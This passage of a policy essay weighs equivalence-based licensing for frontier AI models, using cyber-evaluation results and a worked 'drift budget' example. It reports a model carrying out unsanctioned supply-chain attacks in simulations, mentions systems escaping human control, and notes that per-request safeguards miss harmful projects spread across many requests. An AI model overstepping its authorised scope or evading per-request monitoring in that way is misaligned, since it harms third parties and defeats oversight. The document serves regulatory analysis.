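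Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main reservations about the result. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so the result doesn't show that a member of the public could attack a real company this way. But switching off safeguards is the right way to compare underlying abilities, and in that comparison two models from the same company, months apart, were very far from equivalent.

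Another set of tests shows a more gradual picture. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14 per cent | 63 per cent |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15 per cent | 30 per cent |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17 per cent | 39 per cent |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0 | 0 |
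| CyScenarioBench | 27 per cent | 59 per cent |

Such a rise may or may not count as a new kind of hazard, again depending on how broadly the regulator defines the hazard. If the hazard is "help with cyber-attacks", both models have it and one has more. If it is "breaking into a well-protected network with nobody directing the attack", AISI's results suggest that only the later models have it. The narrower definition is more useful here because the defences differ. A developer can look for suspicious requests from a person when a model assists an attacker, but also has to watch what the model does when it works alone.

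A cheaper model can cause more total harm than its predecessor even if it is equally dangerous per use, because people may use it more. According to OpenAI figures cited by Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. If people used a new model three times as much as the old one and each use were as dangerous as before, total harm would triple. The robotaxi that was safer per mile but caused more crashes posed the same problem.

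### What the tests can measure

A comparison needs a test on which both models score somewhere in the middle. AISI's network was too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol and too easy for its successors. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is statistically compatible with any true success rate above about 78 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". A licensing agency would need a steady supply of harder tests and would have to run the old baseline model on each one.

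Realistic tests also tend to be small. One of Irregular's suites has 22 challenges, so each challenge is worth about 4.5 percentage points, and no regulator could use the suite to enforce a margin of two points. Thousands of short tasks would give a precise result, but they would be weaker evidence of whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish.

Behaviour is even harder to compare. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, since a model may overstep less often overall but more often in one kind of situation. Such a model would pass if the applicant could choose the test, but not if it were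 judged on its worst result. The regulator should therefore assess each kind of misbehaviour separately, as the EU's railway method does with hazards, because an average can hide a serious failure.

### Limiting and reversing a mistake

When a company runs a model on its own computers, a regulator can largely reverse an approval. The June export controls ended public access to two Anthropic models, and OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 worked much like NHTSA's cap on vehicle numbers. Withdrawal stops further use, but it does not undo an attack or erase what users have already learned.

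Once a company publishes a model's parameters, neither the company nor the regulator can recall the copies. People can also remove the safeguards, so an equivalence claim that relies on them fails. A licence for a downloadable model would have to rest on what the model can do without its safeguards.

There is also no general guarantee that developers can shut down the models they host. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, which is promoting an AI Kill Switch Act, argues that "no law guarantees" this ability when a system escapes human control. The bill would require the largest developers to maintain the ability to shut down their models. A licensing agency could impose the same condition, and would have to test the shutdown procedure before relying on it.

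### Faults that appear too late

Ordinary faults should show up quickly in a product with very many users. A model that often gives bad medical advice or deletes people's files will attract complaints within days. Deliberate misuse can take longer to notice because the people responsible hide it.

Rare disasters cause the most trouble for a method that relies on experience. Suppose a model has a fault that would cause one disaster every ten years on average, and a new model replaces it after four months. The chance that the fault causes a disaster in that time is about 3 per cent. In the other 97 per cent of cases, the model has a clean record when it is replaced, and the developer can cite that record as evidence that the new model is safe, even if it has the same fault.

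Outside testing may also come too late. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and AISI published its results on 1 December. Two weeks is fast for this kind of research, but under a licence the regulator would need the results before release.

The five premises therefore hold reasonably well for close variants of a reviewed model that stay on the developer's own computers. For a model that advances the frontier, the premise that the hazards are similar is the weakest, and better data can't make it stronger.

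### The case for using equivalence anyway

That group could account for most of a regulator's work, because developers release smaller, faster and cheaper versions far more often than they make a large advance. Sending every one through a full review would waste effort. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, describes one model for the hardest projects and an efficient one for everyday work. The July version of the FRONTIER bill would require a transparency report for each new or "substantially modified" model, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). An equivalence test is a sensible way to decide which modifications count as substantial.

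The reply is limited because a version number is a poor guide to risk. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 has a section on cybersecurity capabilities, and Rojas lists stronger cyber performance among the changes. A regulator should require test results before a developer can call a model a "variant".

Another good argument for equivalence is that it would save staff time. METR's work on a single risk at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. At that rate, a full review of four risks would take about 110 person-weeks, and the EU AI Office's evaluation unit of 36 people could complete about 15 a year if each person worked 46 weeks and did nothing else. METR was not reviewing a product for release, so the figure is only a guide, but an agency would probably soon have a queue. Running two models on the same tests takes much less staff time,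 and the staff this frees could work on models that are really new.

Defenders of equivalence are also only partly right that nobody has agreed on an absolute limit. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's draft bill, as reported in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), uses nearly the same figures.

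Two quite different drafts set the same threshold for how bad a disaster has to be, but neither gives a number for how likely it may be. The FRONTIER text requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, while Anthropic's draft requires an imminent threat. Aviation's limit on engine shutdowns works because it states a rate and engines fail often enough for airlines to count the failures. A regulator could easily set a limit of, say, one AI catastrophe in 10,000 model-years, but could not check it by counting.

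But an equivalence standard hides that difficulty without removing it. A regulator that approves a model because it is as safe as GPT-5.6 accepts GPT-5.6's probability of disaster, whatever that is.

### Safety cases, thresholds and drug-style approval

The three main rivals to equivalence each do without some of the five premises.

A safety case needs no baseline, so unlike an equivalence claim, it can deal with a hazard that no earlier model had. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described in 2024 how a developer might build one for advanced AI, and AISI has done research on the method. The developer might argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or that the safeguards would hold even if it tried. The weakness of a safety case is that a well-written argument may persuade reviewers who lack the time or the access to test it. Someone must also decide what "safe enough" means.

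Capability thresholds set a level of dangerous ability at which stronger duties begin. OpenAI and Anthropic use them in their own frameworks, and the June executive order directs the National Security Agency to set one for cyber abilities. A fixed threshold doesn't move when competitors release riskier models, and a model far below it needs little further study. People can still disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold also doesn't establish which safeguards are enough.

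Drug-style approval requires the developer to prove safety directly, in stages, before general sale. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed AI oversight modelled on the FDA, and MONITOR, with its approval requirement, is the closest current bill. Limited previews already resemble early clinical trials, since a few selected users get access before the public. But a drug trial measures what happens to patients, while a preview among trusted partners reveals little about what attackers would do. Approval is also slow. It typically takes almost a year for an AI medical device that needs premarket approval, and a frontier model can be out of date by then.

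SAFE combines government tests with standards and limits on growth. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills but object that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. By METR's central estimate, Anthropic would make as much progress in 18 months as in 34 months at the older pace.

The choice also affects who loses when evidence is missing. Under an equivalence standard or drug-style approval, the developer loses if it can't prove its case. Under Anthropic's draft, a model would stay available unless the government could show an imminent threat. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise the draft. For a harm that nobody can measure well, who bears the burden of proof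 may matter more than the exact wording of the test.

A regulator could require a safety case and a full review for each model that moves the frontier, and use equivalence only for close variants of models that have passed. The FDA combines De Novo review with 510(k) clearance in this way. The EU's approach to safe reference models is similar, although the developer makes the judgement itself.

### A fast route with a drift budget

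Suppose a regulator has fully reviewed one model, the anchor, and found its risks acceptable with its current safeguards. The anchor completes 20 per cent of a set of 4,000 short cyber tasks, and 1 per cent of dangerous requests get past its safeguards. All figures in this example are invented.

A later model can use a fast route if it meets five conditions:

- It creates no materially new way to cause harm.
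- Its cyber score is less than 2 points above the previous release's.
- Its cyber score is less than 5 points above the anchor's.
- The share of dangerous requests that get through is less than half a point above the anchor's.
- The developer runs the model on its own computers and can withdraw it.

For each numerical condition, the regulator uses the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the difference.

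The 5-point limit caps the total drift from the model the regulator reviewed. Without it, a 2-point allowance per release could take the score from 20 to 30 per cent in five releases, and the last model would complete one and a half times as many tasks as the reviewed one.

| Release | Highest score with a 2-point allowance only | Highest score with a 5-point drift budget as well |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 20 | 20 |
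| 1 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 26 | 25 |
| 4 | 28 | 25 |
| 5 | 30 | 25 |

A developer that uses up its budget has to return for a full review, which may set a new anchor. The reviewers must decide whether the higher level of ability is acceptable, given the safeguards and the state of people's defences. If they simply adopted the latest score as the new anchor, the drift would continue in larger steps.

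Unlike an expiry date, the budget also runs out sooner when progress is faster. A developer that would have used it up in a year at the old pace would do so in a little over six months at METR's central estimate. A jump like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's medium tasks, from 15 to 30 per cent, would use three times the whole budget in one release.

### Three applications

Three releases after the anchor, the developer's current flagship scores 23 per cent. The developer now applies for licences for three more models. On the cyber tasks, any two of its models get different results on about 10 per cent of items, so the upper limit on the difference between their scores is about 0.8 points above the measured difference. The safeguard test uses 10,000 dangerous requests for each model.

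| | Smaller copy | Slightly stronger successor | Model with a new capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber score | 18 | 24 | 22 |
| Upper limit on the change from the flagship (must be below 2) | −4.2 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Upper limit on the change from the anchor (must be below 5) | −1.2 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Dangerous requests that get through | 1.1 per cent | 0.9 per cent | 1.0 per cent |
| Upper limit on the change from the anchor (must be below 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
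| Materially new way to cause harm? | No | No | Yes |
| Decision | License | License, with almost no budget left | Full review |

The smaller copy is the easy case, but the regulator should still test its safeguards separately, because compressing a model can weaken its refusals. In this case the copy's safeguards are slightly worse than the anchor's but still within the margin. The copy is also much cheaper to run, so it may attract more users, and three times as many users could produce three times as many successful misuses. The regulator therefore asks for monthly figures on use and blocked requests. If the company later wants to publish the copy's parameters, it has to apply again, because the safeguard results would then be worthless and nobody could withdraw the model.

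The successor passes every test, but it has used 4.8 of the 5 points. Comparing it with the anchor shows that the next release will need a full review if it is any more capable than this one. A regulator that compared it only with the flagship would miss this and see a routine update. The developer can start the review early, and the regulator can give notice of the requirement in the terms of the licence.

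The third model has a lower cyber score than the flagship, and its safeguards work as well as the anchor's. But it has a new ability to keep notes, pass them to other copies of itself, and continue a task for weeks. The 4,000 short tasks don't measure this ability. The safeguards don't address it either, because they check one request at a time, and someone could spread a harmful project over many requests that each look innocent. No existing model provides a baseline for this hazard, so the third model can't use the fast route, whatever its scores are.

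The regulator still doesn't have to refuse the licence outright. It can write extra requirements for the new feature, as the FAA does with special conditions, and ask for a safety case showing how the developer would detect a harmful project that runs for weeks. Meanwhile, it can let a few hundred vetted users try the model, with a limit of one day per task and a tested way to stop every copy at once. The one-day limit stays until the developer shows that its monitoring would detect such a project. The regulator can then lengthen the limit in steps and eventually make this model the anchor for others with the same feature.
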